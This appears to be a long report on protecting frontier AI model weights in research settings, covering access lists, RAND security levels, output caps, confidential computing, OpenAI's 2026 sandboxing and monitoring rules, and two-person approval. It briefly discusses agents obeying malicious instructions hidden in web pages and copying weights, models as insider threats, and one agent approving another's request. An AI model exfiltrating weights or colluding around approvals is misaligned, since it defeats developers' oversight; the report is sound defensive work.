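OpenAI described a system of this kind in 2024. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that an internal tool called AccessManager gave researchers time-limited access with as few privileges as possible. Researchers often ask for a broad role because finding the right narrow one takes effort. According to OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI*, staff could search for the resource they needed, and GPT-4 would suggest narrow roles that gave access to it. People still checked each request, since the model might suggest the wrong role.

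Some permissions will outlast their purpose anyway, so someone has to review them. A project lead who receives 60 names and a box to tick will probably approve all 60. Reviews work better if the list shows when each person last opened the files and anyone the lead does not confirm loses access. If the request system is quick, a researcher removed by mistake loses only a few minutes.

### How RAND's requirement tightens

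RAND's benchmarks become stricter about both who gets access and how long they keep it.

| Level | Who may have access to the weights | How access ends |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | "Relevant subgroups of employees" | No specific rule |
| SL2 | Only relevant employees, including the full development team | The security team tracks who and what has access, and frequently removes permissions that nobody needs |
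| SL3 | People with a concrete need, up to fixed limits | Nobody has standing access, and permissions need periodic renewal |

SL1 requires very little. RAND's examples of roles at this level are engineering, human resources and IT, so a company could arguably comply while letting every engineer read the weights. SL2 excludes other teams and, if the reviews work, former members. But RAND does not define "relevant", and if 300 people develop a model, all 300 can have access. The SL2 reviews also cover devices, services and automated processes, which matters because conversion scripts and caching software make many of the research copies.

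At SL3, RAND allows up to 100 people to run their own code on the weights through a system that limits how much data comes out. Up to 50 may work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. These numbers are rough, and RAND elsewhere suggests 50 accounts as an example for the first kind of access.

The wording also leaves open whether the limits apply to each copy, each model or the whole company. If the limits applied to each copy, a developer with 205 research copies could let a different 20 people duplicate each one. It makes more sense to apply the limits to a model together with all its checkpoints and fine-tunes, because stealing any of the good ones would be enough for a thief.

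Short access lists also make other SL3 measures easier to carry out. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for everyone with access to weights. That means 800 screenings a year for 400 people, compared with 100 for 50 people.

### Dividing up ideas as well as files

Need-to-know access matters even more for algorithmic insights, the techniques behind better models, because they are harder to confine than files. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call compartmentalisation, the division of information into separately controlled parts, the "central organizing principle" of protecting insights. They also describe it as the main structural defence against sophisticated insiders, including employees planted by a foreign state, because it prevents any one person from collecting everything.

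The report illustrates this with an invented company in which one team has found a much cheaper way to train models. Dr. Chen, who works on training data, needs to know how the savings depend on the mix of data. Without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read, and Chen downloads it to her laptop. At the second of the report's five levels for insights, her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary of the part she needs. An attacker who takes over her account would then get only the summary.

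The second level relies on managers' judgement. At the third level, each compartment has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement, and software enforces the boundaries between compartments. It logs the transfer of the summary and raises an alert because the two teams have never exchanged material. The fourth level gives each compartment separate encryption keys, so someone who controls every server in Dr. Chen's compartment still can't read the other team's files. At the fifth level, the teams work in separate buildings and Dr. Chen doesn't know who is on the other team.

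Sharing a summary instead of the full data is also easy to do with model weights. A colleague who asks for a checkpoint may only want its test scores or a few hundred sample answers, and the owner can send those instead of 2 TB of files.

The experts in this study strongly agreed that insights need to be compartmentalized. However, most of the 20 workshop participants came from security, and only one had expertise in AI research. The study is therefore better evidence of how insights leak than of how much compartments would disrupt research.

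### Secrecy and openness inside OpenAI

OpenAI restricted employees to projects they were specifically cleared for, a practice it called "information tenting", according to a July 2025 Financial Times account summarised by The Decoder. One such project was the o1 model, codenamed Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* adds that only cleared staff could discuss Strawberry in communal offices, and that some employees found the rules almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. OpenAI has since refined the policy.

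A November 2026 Reuters investigation, carried by NDTV, describes broad internal access at OpenAI. Five people familiar with the matter said that employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, including with senior leaders and the board. Most of the company's code was in a single shared repository, so anyone with access to the code could see details of sensitive projects they didn't work on. The repository was large and confusing, which may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search that much material. OpenAI also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

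OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and not its model weights. One of the sources also said that the company had restricted access to sensitive work. Reuters reported, citing one unnamed person, that in August an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

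Both accounts can be true, because a company can restrict access to its most secret project and leave much else open. The Reuters report does not show that ordinary staff could read weights. Shared code can still help a thief, since code that loads a model often reveals where the files are and which account opens them.

Two break-ins at OpenAI show why it matters how much a single account can reach. In 2023, a hacker got into an internal forum and took details of the company's designs, but did not reach the systems where it builds its models (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked*). This is modest evidence that keeping systems separate helps. The security firm Hacktron AI says that in July 2026, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached some internal systems, including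 the shared repository. OpenAI thanked them and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

OpenAI announced on November 3 that its next round of security work would cover outside testing and rewards of up to $172,000 for finding flaws, according to a statement quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. This work should make break-ins harder, but it would not by itself reduce how much an intruder can read with an ordinary employee's account.

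### Whose permissions an AI agent gets

An AI agent is a program in which a model carries out a task in many steps, running commands and opening files without asking a person each time. Agents need accounts to open anything, so a developer should treat them as account holders in their own right. A researcher may run dozens of agents at once, and each can read far faster than a person.

The simplest arrangement is to give an AI agent all the permissions of the person who started it. If a researcher belongs to eight projects, their agent can then read the weights of all eight, even if its task is to fix a plotting script. An agent that misunderstands its instructions, or follows malicious ones hidden in a web page, could copy any of those weights.

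If all the agents on a research platform share an account that can read every model, someone without access to a checkpoint can ask an agent to open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that internal AI tools may similarly show restricted information to people who aren't authorized to see it. An internal search tool should therefore check the permissions of the person asking every time it answers, because permissions may have changed since it indexed the documents.

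The OpenAI engineer accused of planting the recording device is also accused of misusing such a tool. According to a court filing that Reuters describes, he used it to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. Reuters does not say whether he could have opened those documents without the tool. Even if he could have, a good search tool removes the protection of being hard to find.

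A safer rule is to give an agent only those of its user's permissions that its task requires. Suppose a researcher may read 30 model copies and asks an agent to evaluate one of them. The agent can read only that copy and write its results to a single folder, and it loses both permissions when the task ends. If it starts other agents, it can give them only permissions it has itself.

Determining *T* is difficult because people often don't know in advance which files a task will need. The agent can start with very little access and request more. If it asks too often, people will approve requests without reading them, so the system could approve requests for ordinary files automatically and have a person decide on any request for weights.

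In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, argues that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. OpenAI's research safeguards now include limits on what AI systems can access. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. Such a pause protects weights well but stops useful work, while narrow permissions let most agents continue.

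### What need-to-know costs researchers

Thiergart wants AI companies to reach the highest security level, but she said that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US insider-threat programmes would bring "prohibitive productivity costs" to an industry that has to keep innovating. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so tense. His description of their priorities suggests that companies may not adopt even manageable measures unless something pushes them to.

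There are good reasons to worry that limiting access will hurt research. Researchers can't spot mistakes in work they aren't allowed to see, and two teams may spend months on the same idea without knowing it. Reuters notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open culture, partly to attract staff and partly because openness can lead to breakthroughs. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* says that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration, but it gives no measurements. OpenAI says that higher standards for its research environments have brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but those standards cover much more than who can read what.

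The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted disagreed about whether strict measures were worth the cost. Most on both sides accepted that the measures would help and that they were expensive. They were divided because they disagreed about how much protection a particular company's ideas deserve.

Restricting files hinders research less than restricting ideas, because people can discuss a training method, read the results and criticise the experiment without access to the weights. It mainly hinders researchers who need the files themselves, such as those who compare many checkpoints.

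Several partial measures keep much of the benefit. A developer can let all research staff browse most of the registry, so they know which models exist and whom to ask, while restricting the files. Teams can share test results and sample answers widely. Within a secret project, a developer can grant access to the plans, code and weights separately, which would address the complaint that staff had either everything or nothing. The developer could also apply strict limits only to copies graded SL3 or higher, leaving weak checkpoints and small test models open for experiments.

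These measures do little to stop a dishonest person on a project that has access. RAND's higher security levels add approval by a second person and interfaces that let people use a model without reading its weights. Both slow work down more than keeping a short list of people who can read the weights.

### Shrinking one reader list

Suppose the developer in the running example checks who can read the final base model, which it graded SL3. The storage system lists 400 people, all with standing access. The numbers in this example are invented, but each step uses information that a registry or staff directory would contain.

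| Step | People removed | People left | What the removed people lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the group for the whole research department, but keep its 12 members with a current task | 198 | 202 | Nothing they were using |
| Remove people who have moved to other teams | 20 | 182 | Nothing their new work needs |
| Remove people who have not opened the files for 90 days | 62 | 120 | A few minutes if they need to ask again |
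| Move people who only send prompts to a service that answers them | 72 | 48 | The ability to read the files |
| Replace standing access with one-day permissions | 0 | 48 | Nobody leaves the list, but requests take time |

The first three steps remove 280 people, or 70 percent of the list, with almost no disruption to research. The fourth requires someone to build and run the service. The final 48 people would just fit within RAND's SL3 limit of 50 people working directly with weights on an isolated network, though no more than 20 of them could make copies.

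A rough calculation shows how much a shorter access list reduces the risk. Suppose an attacker has a 0.5 percent chance each year of recruiting or hacking any given person with read access, and that these events are independent. With *n* readers, the chance of at least one success in a year is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which is 87 percent for 400 readers, 45 percent for 120 and 21 percent for 48. The true figures would differ because one phishing campaign can catch many people at once, so the events are not independent. The 0.5 percent is also a guess, but a shorter list is safer whatever the rate.

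One-day permissions offer less protection against attackers who can wait. If each of the 48 needs the files one working day a week, about ten have permission at any moment. An attacker who tried a stolen account once, at a random moment, would find it had permission about a fifth of the time, which would cut the yearly chance of theft to about 5 percent. But an attacker who can control an account undetected for a week will probably see it receive permission, or can request it. Temporary access is therefore most useful against attackers who don't wait and against the misuse of forgotten accounts.

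The burden of access requests depends mostly on how quickly they are approved. If each of the 48 researchers makes one request a week and each request takes ten minutes of someone's time, the total is eight hours a week. If each request waits a day for a manager, the waits could delay up to 48 days of researchers' work every week. The system should therefore approve requests from current project members automatically, and a person should check requests from outside the project.

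The storage system also lists 25 service accounts, which belong to programs. The developer can delete the 11 that served finished projects. Each of the other 14 should be able to read only the files its job uses. The backup program needs even less access, because it can copy the encrypted files without the key that opens them.

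## Letting researchers use a model without copying it

The 48 people left on the base model's access list can still copy it, because a program that can read a file can also write its contents somewhere else. From SL3 upward, RAND recommends that even authorised users have no direct read access to any copy of the weights. They would work through a software interface that returns only results and makes copying the weights hard.

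RAND suggests three ways to build such an interface and recommends that all access to every copy go through at least one of them. The developer can offer functions that its security team has reviewed, let researchers run any code but cap the output, or keep the weights on a network with no outside connection.

### Functions that return results instead of weights

The simplest function takes text and returns tokens. This is enough for much research. For example, a safety team measuring what a helpful-only variant knows about virology needs only its answers. RAND would also let the function return logits, the model's scores for every possible next token. Logits help researchers measure how confident a model is, but they contain far more data. If the model chooses among 100,000 tokens and each score takes two bytes, the logits for each generated token take up 200 KB, while the token itself takes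 up about two bytes.

Fine-tuning needs more than answers, because each training step adjusts the model according to its errors. RAND's proposal divides the step between the researcher's machine and the server that holds the weights:

1. The researcher's program turns a training example into vectors, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, and sends them to the server.
2. The server runs a forward pass, which takes the vectors through the model, and returns the output of the last layer.
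3. The researcher's program compares this output with the desired answer and calculates a gradient, which indicates how the output should change to reduce the error.
4. The server runs a backward pass, which works back through the model from that gradient, and returns the gradient for the original input vectors.

The researcher chooses the data and the definition of error without seeing the weights. The returned gradient is enough to train something that sits in front of the model, such as a set of learned input vectors. Changing the model itself would also require the server to update its own weights or an adapter that it stores. RAND does not spell out this step, but it would have the benefit of leaving the finished fine-tune in central storage without anyone having handled the file.

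Some jobs, such as averaging several checkpoints, compressing a model or converting it for testing, have to read the weights and write a new copy, but no person needs to see the weights. A reviewed program can do these jobs entirely inside the protected storage and register each new copy. This would also prevent unregistered copies like the 20 that conversion scripts left in the earlier example.

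RAND wants any code that touches the weights to be small and use few outside libraries. For sufficiently capable models, it also rules out any route around the limits, so a developer can't leave the old shared disk open for people who find the new functions slow.

### Why a harmless-looking function can leak the weights

A model's answers depend on its weights, so each answer reveals a tiny amount about them, and a program can request billions of answers. RAND's simplest example is a function that returns the weight at a chosen position, which a thief could call repeatedly to copy the whole model. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own loss function, the formula that measures the model's error, because they could write one that outputs information about the weights.

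An ordinary question-and-answer service can also leak information about a model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites research in which an attacker could gradually extract approximate weights or architectural details through a model's public interface. It recommends that every application use the model through a narrow interface with defences against theft.

A reviewer has to consider what a very large number of calls would reveal, and what someone could learn by combining two functions that are each safe alone. Offering a fixed list of loss functions, rounding the results and limiting each person's calls all help. Developers can also check that a server's responses are ones the model would have produced. According to *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), this limits this kind of leak but cannot remove it.

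RAND's functions for fine-tuning need the same care. In a model whose layers are 10,000 numbers wide, the forward pass returns 20 KB of precise values for each token, which is probably why RAND would open these functions only to trusted researchers. Reviewers can't be sure they have found every leak, so it makes sense to also limit the total amount of data that can come out.

### Limiting how much data can leave

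*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends limiting egress on every outbound channel with rate limits, quotas and fixed formats, and monitoring the traffic. Such limits are especially useful because the developer doesn't have to predict the method of theft. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out, if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in.

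The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example takes up 2 TB, or 16 trillion bits. At 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s), about the speed of a home broadband connection, a thief could send it out in 44 hours, within a long weekend. At 1 Mbit/s it would take 185 days, which gives the security team much longer to notice. The last column of the table uses RAND's example cap of 400 KB per hour.

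| What the thief sends | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 400 KB per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights in BF16 | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days | 570 years |
| A four-bit copy | 500 GB | 11 hours | 46 days | 143 years |
| A quarter of a four-bit copy | 125 GB | 2.8 hours | 12 days | 36 years |
| An adapter | 50 MB | 4 seconds | Under 7 minutes | 5 days |

A developer who bases the cap on the first row will set it too high. RAND recommends assuming that the effective size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than their size in memory, because weights can be compressed and stealing part of a model may be enough. A larger margin may be wise, since Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, compressed a small model sixteenfold with little loss. The same ratio would shrink the 2 TB model to 125 GB, as in the third row of the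 table.

A cap on outbound data protects adapters only by keeping their base model from leaving. If the base model has already leaked or is openly available, the developer has to let researchers use the adapters only through reviewed functions.

RAND equates 400 KB per hour with about 100 bits per second, but the correct figure is nearly 900. It also suggests that each approved researcher could have 1 GB of output a month, with perhaps 50 such accounts. One dishonest researcher could then remove 12 GB a year, or 0.6 percent of the 2 TB model. Someone who controlled all 50 accounts could take 50 GB a month and would have the 125 GB in about eleven weeks.

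RAND elsewhere suggests limiting total output to less than 1 percent of the weights per year, which for this model is 20 GB. If all 50 researchers used their full quotas, they would reach that limit in 12 days, so the developer needs a cap on the total as well as on each person. Shared equally, 20 GB a year gives each researcher about 33 MB a month, or roughly five million words of plain text, which is plenty for test results and sample answers.

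The total also has to cover all copies of a model together. If ten project stores each hold the same base model and each has its own cap, an attacker who gets into all ten can take a different tenth from each and copy the whole model ten times faster. Deleting spare copies prevents this.

At SL3, RAND applies the cap only where researchers run their own code. At SL4 it covers every connection to the protected systems, and hardware enforces it, for instance through cables with limited bandwidth, so an attacker who takes over an administrator's account can't raise it. RAND's example for SL4 is 5 percent of the weights per year, which for the 2 TB model is 100 GB, or about 25 kilobits per second. If sixteenfold compression works on large models, an attacker could shrink the weights to 125 GB and get them out in 15 months at that rate, so 5 percent looks too generous. RAND says that setting the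 threshold accurately needs more research.

With a cap this tight, the fine-tuning functions described above would no longer be practical from outside, since a 1,000-token example produces 20 MB of final-layer output. The program that calculates the error would have to run next to the model. Thiergart and colleagues, whose SL5 standard also relies on a hardware cap, suggest moving systems that need a lot of data inside the boundary and shrinking what has to cross it. A developer can send only the model's answer, without its intermediate reasoning, or combine thousands of test results into one score. A strong model can also write an experiment plan for weaker models outside the boundary to carry out.

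*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests compressing legitimate answers. Natural language compresses much better than weights do, so this lets a developer tighten the cap with less harm to users. The paper also proposes that the most capable models communicate only by answering short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full text.

The best-documented limit of this kind in use is Anthropic's. *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold weights, which let the company block traffic when unusual volumes suggest theft. Anthropic expected to eventually lower the limits until even an attacker deep inside its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected, so in 2025 they were not yet that low. To build the controls, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it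 detect and respond to attacks. A developer may get that benefit from the start, before its limits are tight enough to stop theft.

### Research that needs the model's internal values

These restrictions hinder interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its answers, more than other research. Interpretability researchers examine a model's weights and its activations, the numbers each layer calculates while the model processes text. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular software for interpretability and debugging, satisfy none of its three alternatives because they give the user full access to the weights.

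Much of this work needs only the activations, but they take up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers, each 10,000 numbers wide, and each number takes two bytes, one token produces 2 MB of activations. A researcher with RAND's quota of 1 GB a month could export the activations for 500 tokens, about a page of text. The activations for a million tokens take up 2 TB, as much as the model itself, so any cap that stops someone from removing the weights also stops them from removing that many activations.

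The analysis therefore has to run where the data is. Under the output cap, a researcher can upload any program, which can read activations and weights freely on the server but return only a summary. For example, the program might train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect from the activations whether the model believes a statement. The probe's accuracy at each of 100 layers fits in a few kilobytes. A program can also test whether a layer matters for an answer by altering that layer's activations and returning only the change in the final output. This suits researchers who know what they are looking for. It is much worse for exploring, where someone might draw a hundred charts before finding a useful one, although small images would fit within the quota.

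RAND's isolated network gives researchers the most freedom. They can run any code on the weights and look at as much output as they like, on machines with no outside network connection and with USB and Bluetooth disabled. Guards have to make sure no storage device enters or leaves the room. RAND calls this promising for the most flexible work, but more expensive and difficult to scale. It also relies on people not being able to take much information out in their heads or on paper, and RAND expects that checking for hidden electronics may become harder.

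| Research | What the researcher needs to take away | Suitable interface |
|---|---|---|
| Testing what a model knows or will do | Answers and scores | Text in, tokens out |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Progress reports, while the new model stays on the server | Reviewed training functions |
| Merging, compressing or converting checkpoints | Confirmation that it worked | Reviewed job that writes to registered storage |
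| Interpretability with a defined question | Summaries of activations | Any code, with capped output |
| Open-ended interpretability, difficult debugging | Notes and conclusions | Isolated network |

At SL5, RAND expects training, and research that reads the weights directly, to move onto a completely isolated network. Several people must approve any data that leaves, and the total may not exceed 50 GB a month. That limit is loose for a 2 TB model, for the reason given above, so security would depend mostly on the approvals. Thiergart and colleagues would instead run interpretability research inside weight enclaves, where their ban on interactive coding would apply.

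A researcher can avoid some of this by developing a method on a small or openly available model, then submitting the finished program to run on the closed one. The approach fails when the behaviour under study appears only in the strongest models, which also have the most valuable weights.

### Encryption while the model is running

All these interfaces depend on the server itself being trustworthy. Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but a processor has to decrypt them to calculate with them. An attacker who controls the server's operating system at that moment can read them from memory without using any interface.

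Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor that neither the rest of the machine nor its administrators can read. When a TEE starts, it computes a hash of the code it has loaded and signs the result with a key built into the chip. This statement, called an attestation, lets another system check that the chip is genuine and running approved code before sending it anything secret. The TEE then decrypts the weights, runs the model and releases only the answer.

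RAND includes confidential computing at SL4 "when available", citing an overwhelming consensus among its experts that it matters. The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the areas they considered. Under RAND's conditions, the TEE must withstand physical attacks, generate the encryption key and never release it, and run only audited, signed code that has no way to output the weights.

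Current hardware falls short of this. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs rely on a TEE in the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code. A flaw in that processor could therefore expose weights on the GPU. The makers of commercial systems also don't promise to stop physical attacks. And checking each operation separately does not prevent someone from combining several permitted operations to smuggle data out. Thiergart and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to fuse the operations into larger units that the developer has verified as a whole, though this may be complicated to implement.

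These problems grow with the size of the cluster. A 2 TB model has to be spread over many GPUs, which constantly exchange data while it runs, and a large training job uses thousands. Every GPU needs its own attestation, and the hardware has to encrypt every link between them. Neither RAND's benchmarks nor the SL5 standard measures how much this slows a training run, so a developer would have to test it on its own machines. Thiergart and colleagues add that new security features in chips take years to develop, so developers have to press manufacturers for these features well in advance.

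Confidential computing also suits research less well than finished products. A product can run the same approved program for weeks, but a researcher may change the code twenty times a day, and each version needs a new approval. A TEE does not stop leaks through approved code either, so a researcher who is allowed to call a function that leaks information can still get that information. RAND accepts less flexibility in its design for SL5 data centres that only run trained models, and lists fixed software and limited connectivity as reasons the design does not suit general use.

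RAND's strictest proposal is a tamper-proof device that holds the weights permanently and can perform only inference and limited fine-tuning. In 2024 RAND knew of no such device. *AI Security Priorities* ranks building such a device eighth in importance.

### OpenAI's rules for research workloads in August 2026

OpenAI has given the fullest public account of tightening a research environment while people were using it. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced isolated test environments, restricted network access, and stronger protection and encryption for weights. OpenAI published more detailed rules on August 18:

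- **Isolation of workloads.** Code written by a model, and any other untrusted code, must run in a stronger sandbox, a closed environment that limits what the code can reach. The same applies to software that an attacker could compromise through a model's output.
- **Isolation from the internet.** The company designed its network so that breaking into one workload or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet or another internal network.
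- **Fewer shared services and standing privileges.** OpenAI removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and began using its own models to test the boundaries continuously with simulated attacks.

The strictest version applies to work involving Astra, models built for cybersecurity, and all other cyber-related research. OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Small detectors read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The detectors can use this internal data, which is too large to export, because they run beside the model.

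The delays were considerable. After pausing code execution in research clusters, OpenAI restored a narrower way to run code "fairly quickly", then decided case by case which workloads could resume. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and other research continued. On August 18, many Astra workloads were still waiting to move to the new environments, with safety and alignment research given priority.

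OpenAI estimates that ongoing monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the inference it monitors, or one extra GPU for every five, though this varies widely between workloads. The company did not say how much of the delay came from each measure, so other developers can't use its experience to estimate how much delay sandboxes alone would cause.

OpenAI's rules cover only part of the risk to research copies. A sandbox with no internet access would stop scripts inside it, whether written by a model or a person, from uploading a checkpoint, but a researcher could still open the checkpoint from an ordinary account outside the sandbox. OpenAI has not said whether its researchers can still read weight files directly, which RAND would prevent at SL3.

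## Requiring two people for sensitive actions

Output caps and isolated networks protect weights only until somebody changes those controls. Someone must be able to raise a cap, grant read access or send a copy to another data centre. If one person can do these things alone, the developer depends on that person's honesty and on the security of their account. The usual remedy is a two-person rule, which requires two authorised people to take part in a sensitive action, each able to notice if the other does something wrong. The best-known version protects American nuclear weapons.

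### How the US military applies the rule to nuclear weapons

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during any operation with a nuclear weapon, unless a specific safety rule makes an exception. Both must be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised step. Everyone with physical access must be certified under a reliability programme, and the number of people involved must be as small as the work allows.

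The US Air Force (2020) calls areas where nobody may be alone "no-lone zones". Each member of a two-person team must have a reliability certificate and safety training, know the task's safety requirements, be able to spot a wrong act promptly, and be assigned to the task. Anyone who sees a wrong act must stop and report it. It is a violation if a lone person has the chance to tamper with a weapon, even if nothing happens.

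Further rules limit who can pair with whom:

- People who control entry to a no-lone zone may not form a team with people inside it.
- Two people who have only interim reliability certificates may not pair up.
- A Department of Defense directive keeps people with "Sigma 14" access, which covers ways to defeat a weapon's safeguards, off teams that could reach a weapon.
- In one case where the Air Force lets a single qualified person watch a door during maintenance, the door has two combination locks, and nobody may know both combinations.

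The US Air Force has become more modest about what its two-person rule achieves. *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) aimed to ensure that a lone person "cannot" perform a wrong act, while the 2020 instruction aims to "minimize and detect opportunities" for such an act. The newer aim is a better model for an AI developer, which can't realistically promise more.

The rule also fails when people stop checking. In August 2007, crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six cruise missiles with nuclear warheads onto a B-52 bomber, believing the missiles were unarmed. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours that the warheads were missing from storage. Several crews handled the missiles or should have inspected them on the way, but each relied on the one before it, and Air Force investigators found that they had skipped required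 checks.

### Multi-party authorisation in software

In software, the two-person rule is called multi-party authorisation. Suppose a safety researcher wants to send the helpful-only variant T1-helpful-003 to a second data centre for a larger test.

1. **Request.** The researcher signs in with a physical security key and names the exact copy, the destination and the time needed. A request for "access to the research store" would be too vague to judge.
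2. **Reason.** She explains why the test needs the weights in the second data centre. The approver can then check whether the test exists and whether a smaller model would do.
3. **Independent approval.** The software passes the request to someone who neither reports to her nor manages her. That person signs in with a different key. The software rejects any approval from the requester's own account.
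4. **Time-limited permission.** The software allows this one transfer and withdraws the permission after a few hours. If a script does the copying, the approval should include the script's hash, so that nobody can swap in another script afterwards.
5. **Record.** The software saves the request, the reason and both names in a log that neither person can edit.

In its 2025 report on its ASL-3 protections, Anthropic describes a system with nearly all of these steps. Employees who need access to model weights must authenticate with a physical key, give a justification and get a second party's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic says the system makes a single compromised account less likely to expose the weights and gives the security team less to monitor.

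Those benefits apply mainly against outsiders who steal an account. The ASL-3 standard doesn't cover insiders who can request access to weights, so Anthropic doesn't claim that the system would stop two dishonest employees, or one who deceives a colleague. The report also doesn't say how Anthropic chooses the second party. It lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" to the company's controls as work still to do, without saying whether any of them affect two-party control. Outsiders may not learn much more, because Anthropic has published its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* only in redacted form, partly to avoid telling attackers about current protections. All full-time employees can read the full version.

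RAND introduces the requirement at SL3 and tightens it at each level above.

| Level | Where RAND wants more than one person |
|---|---|
| SL1 and SL2 | Nowhere, though each person must have their own account, which any later two-person rule depends on |
| SL3 | At least two people approve changes to sensitive code; several, including a senior executive, approve each full copy; security staff review other sensitive actions before they happen |
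| SL4 | At least 24 hours pass between a proposed change to the code that controls access to weights and its approval; neither one person nor a pair can physically reach the weights without further approval |
| SL5 | Nobody works with the system alone, and several people approve any information that leaves the isolated network |

At SL4, RAND also wants people with direct access to weights to go through a programme like the military's reliability screening, with some monitoring and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. A company can copy the approval software in a few months, but matching the screening will be much harder.

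### Where the comparison with weapons fails

Someone can notice that a warhead is missing, as happened after 36 hours in 2007, but copying a file leaves the original in place. The Air Force can also excuse a momentary lapse in the two-person rule if nobody had the opportunity to do harm, but a person alone with an adapter can copy it in a few seconds.

Watching is also less useful when the action involves files. A colleague at the same screen sees the command that starts a 400-line script but learns little about what the script does. To detect a wrong action, the approver usually has to read the script before it runs, so most of their work happens in advance. Once the job is approved, the requester should not be able to change anything, including while it runs.

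Two accounts also lack the physical separation that protects missile launches. President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* explains that launching from an American missile silo takes two keys, set too far apart for one person to turn both. An attacker who controls two employees' laptops can make a request from one and approve it from the other a minute later. Security keys that need a physical touch make this harder. RAND's 24-hour wait at SL4 is aimed at this attack, since it gives other staff time to see the change and block it.

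The biggest difference is that programs do most of the reading. If the 30 servers in the running example each load the model four times a day, they load it 3,600 times a month with nobody present. An approver who spent two minutes on each load would need 120 hours a month and would soon start approving them without checking. A developer can instead have two people approve the program and the files it may read, let it run as often as necessary, and require a new approval whenever its code or permissions change.

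The Department of Energy's *Two-Person Concept (TPC)* requires that no lone individual have "unrestricted access" to a nuclear explosive or other crucial asset. This definition suits files better than the military's rule about presence, because a researcher who can run an approved evaluation but can't alter it or export the files has restricted access even when working alone.

### Which research actions need a second person

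An action should require two people if it is rare and could expose the weights in a way the developer can't undo. Expanding the list of people who can read the weights qualifies because one careless change can give a whole department access. Changing the logging also qualifies because it can hide any later theft. The frequencies below are invented, but a developer could get its own from the registry and the access system.

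| Action | Times a month | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a copy outside protected storage | 2 | Two people besides the requester |
| Making another full copy inside protected storage | 3 | Several people, including a senior executive |
| Changing what the logs record or who can alter them | 1 | Two people, at least one from the security team |
| Raising an egress limit | 1 | Two people, at least one from the security team |
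| Adding a person or group to a reader list | 10 | One independent person |
| Lowering a copy's grade | 4 | One independent person |
| Changing the gateway or the approval software | 15 | A second programmer, with a day's wait at SL4 |
| Saving a checkpoint during an approved run | Hundreds | Nobody, within the run's agreed limits |
| Loading weights for an approved job | 3,600 | Nobody, until the job's code or permissions change |

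The first seven rows add up to 36 decisions a month. Some need two or more approvers, so at 15 minutes per approver they take around 11 hours a month across the company.

It is less clear whether people who open weight files directly should need a second person's approval. If the 48 remaining readers of the base model each ask once a week, they make about 200 requests a month. Approving current project members automatically would avoid delaying research, but an attacker who took over one of their accounts could in effect approve their own access. Anthropic's rule prevents this by requiring a second party every time. At SL3 and above, the extra effort is probably worth it, since each reader would approve only about one request a week. Researchers who use an interface that returns only results could still be approved automatically.

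An AI agent should not count as the second person. Someone running two agents could have one make a request and the other approve it, with nobody else involved. Two copies of the same model may also fall for the same trick. Anthropic does use Claude to help review routine code changes, especially to less sensitive files, which seems reasonable for the many small edits where a tired human reviewer might miss more than Claude would.

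### Who chooses the approver

A two-person rule is weak if the requester can choose who approves. Suppose 100 people are eligible to approve exports, and two of them are working together to steal a model. If one makes the request and can choose her approver, she picks her accomplice and the theft succeeds. If the software instead assigns one of the other 99 people at random, the chance of getting the accomplice is about 1 percent.

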